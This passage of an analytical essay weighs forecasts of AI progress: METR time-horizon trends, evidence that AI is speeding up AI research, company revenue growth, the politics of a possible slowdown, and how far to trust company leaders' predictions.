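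The same figures cast some doubt on Naam's claim that agents improve much more slowly in real use. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Because they did better on tasks twice as long, their horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in about seven months. That is at least roughly as fast as METR's trend, which doubles every 196 days.

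Naam's claim is about 80% success, and both claims can be right if agents have improved mainly on tasks they still often fail. A forecast of when agents can do ordinary research unsupervised should start closer to his 16 minutes than to METR's 40 hours. How fast that figure will grow is less certain, because the tasks researchers delegate keep changing.

### Whether AI speeds up its own development

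All six dates are based on the assumption that every doubling takes equally long. Each doubling might take less time than the one before if AI speeds up AI research, or more time if progress becomes harder or computing power runs short. Nine doublings of 3.6 months each take 32 months in total. If the first takes 3.6 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, the total is 22 months, and if each is 10% longer, it is 49 months.

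The best evidence for acceleration is METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Rodriguez explains part of METR's reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones). A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

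Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, because the company's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. Other METR staff disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. He says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

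The effect of extra code on total output depends heavily on how much of that code is useful. In one standard economic model, eight times as much code multiplies total output by 8 to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding is a third of the work, output doubles. If half of the new code adds nothing, useful code increases only fourfold, and output rises to about 1.6 times its original level.

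Naam and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue instead that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. METR also said that its own figure could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

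METR ran an experiment in 2026 that gives sceptics some support. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public competition in which volunteers had cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. METR had six AI models try to reduce the training time further, each with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. People had needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% improvement, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved the time by about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that even the most cost-effective agent was better value than human labour only for budgets of up to $3,300.

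Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and people had already found most of the easy improvements, so the result doesn't rule out a large speed-up today. But it illustrates the main uncertainty, which is whether a speed-up would last. AI could double the pace of research once and then add little more because the remaining problems are harder. Progress will keep accelerating only if each generation of agents adds enough to outweigh that growing difficulty.

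### Money, firms and governments

Faster progress requires money for computing. A company that started at $10 billion a year and tripled its spending annually would be spending $810 billion a year after four years, so growth at that rate can't continue for long unless revenue grows too.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 to date. He points out that more revenue pays for more computing, and that total growth can speed up without any company growing faster. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total.

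Suppose one company earns 10 units and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Total growth can never exceed the faster company's tenfold rate, but a forecaster who saw only the total might expect it to keep accelerating. If the faster company slows down as it gets bigger, total growth will slow as well.

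Revenue is also the best evidence that firms can adopt agents quickly, since customers pay only for what they have begun to use. But Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, expects wider change to be slow. *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian article from Antena 3 based on the *Guardian*'s reporting, quotes him as saying that enormous inertia in the real world will delay a complete transformation of society. He also said that many people had pushed back their forecasts during 2025 as they noticed how uneven AI's performance was.

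These views conflict less than they seem to. A software company can give its programmers a coding agent within a day, while a hospital may need years to change its procedures, contracts and legal responsibilities. A forecast of hours worked or profits has to allow for such delays, so its predicted date could be years later than the date in a forecast of the same agent's test results.

Developers or governments could also deliberately slow AI development. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. A one-year pause would delay every date in the first table by about a year. If developers halved the rate of progress, the remaining wait would roughly double, from seven months to 15 for the earliest date and from five years to ten for the latest.

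Whether a slowdown will happen is mostly a political question, and people who agree about the technology can answer it differently. The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts assume no slowdown, so comparing them with a forecast that allows for one exaggerates the disagreement about agents.

### Why forecasts moved so often

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. By October 2026, he judged that about three of the article's predictions for the end of that year were on track and three or four had underestimated the pace of progress.

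His first error was to allow for a return to the slower trend from before 2024. Over 21 months, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows eightfold, and one that doubles every four months grows 38-fold. A forecaster who splits the difference expects about four doublings, or 17-fold growth. Because the fast trend continued, that forecast would have been too low by more than half.

His second error was to read benchmark scores as if equal gains in percentage points were equally difficult. Suppose a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months. After six months it is 4%, and someone who expects another two points every six months predicts 10% after two years. The actual score would be 32%. (The doubling has to stop before 100%, so this reasoning works only while scores are low.)

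Todd expected a score of 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but AI came within three points of that in September 2026. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. He now thinks his forecast that the leading companies would earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may instead have been too high.

Forecasts also shift when outsiders learn about models that companies haven't released. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models in METR's report made that argument much harder to defend. A reader who revised a forecast the day the report came out was reacting to progress made over several months.

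Even public models can be missing from the data. METR says its published time horizons don't cover all of the most capable models, and when it listed the gaps, its page had no values for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A few late or missing data points can change a trend estimated from only the last year or two.

Small changes in a growth rate have large effects on distant dates. Starting from 16 minutes, each month added to the doubling time delays the forecast date by more than nine months. Mowshowitz makes the same point about acceleration in his newsletter, thezvi. The confidence interval for METR's estimate for Anthropic includes both 1.5 and 2.8 times the company's old pace. A milestone five years away at the old pace would be 40 months away at 1.5 times that pace and 21 months away at 2.8 times.

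The AI Futures Project's revisions look less erratic with this in mind. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported early in 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast had moved to "around 2030" because progress seemed somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. By November he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A forecaster who takes each new measurement seriously will sometimes change direction, and one who had kept the same forecast since 2025 would have ignored much evidence. The swings also show that none of these dates should be treated as precise to within a year.

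### Company leaders' interests and their record

People who distrust forecasts with early dates often point out that AI companies profit from them. The companies do have this motive, because investors will pay more for an AI company if they expect its agents to do much of the world's office work. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest offering ever.

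The best reply to that charge is Todd's finding that leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while most other forecasters were too cautious. If he is right, people who ignored the leaders because of their motives would have made worse forecasts. The leaders' record is stronger for benchmark results and revenue than for changes in ordinary work, where the predictions that agents would transform companies in 2025 were far too early. The record also covers only about 18 months of unusually fast progress, when optimists were likely to do well.

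The companies don't always benefit from making bold claims, either. METR said that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" how much development was accelerating. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic had promised to take specific security and monitoring measures by the time its AI made two years of progress in one, so admitting that it had reached this point would mean those measures were due. There is no evidence that this caused the understatement, but the understatement suggests that the company doesn't always exaggerate.

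The writer Hanania, who thinks of AI as a normal technology, says that people with his view prefer market indicators, whereas those who expect AI to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. But market indicators don't all favor his view. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected, although the absence of large effects on GDP and employment does support him.

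How much to discount a leader's forecast should therefore depend on its subject and whether anyone else can check it. Todd allows for predictions taking up to three times as long to come true. Counted from November 2026, that would move OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher from March 2028 to as late as November 2030, though he based his allowance on six-month predictions. For claims about the present, published records are more useful than any discount. OpenAI reports its own results, but they include some that do little to help it sell agents, such as a 25% success rate at writing the code that runs its own models.
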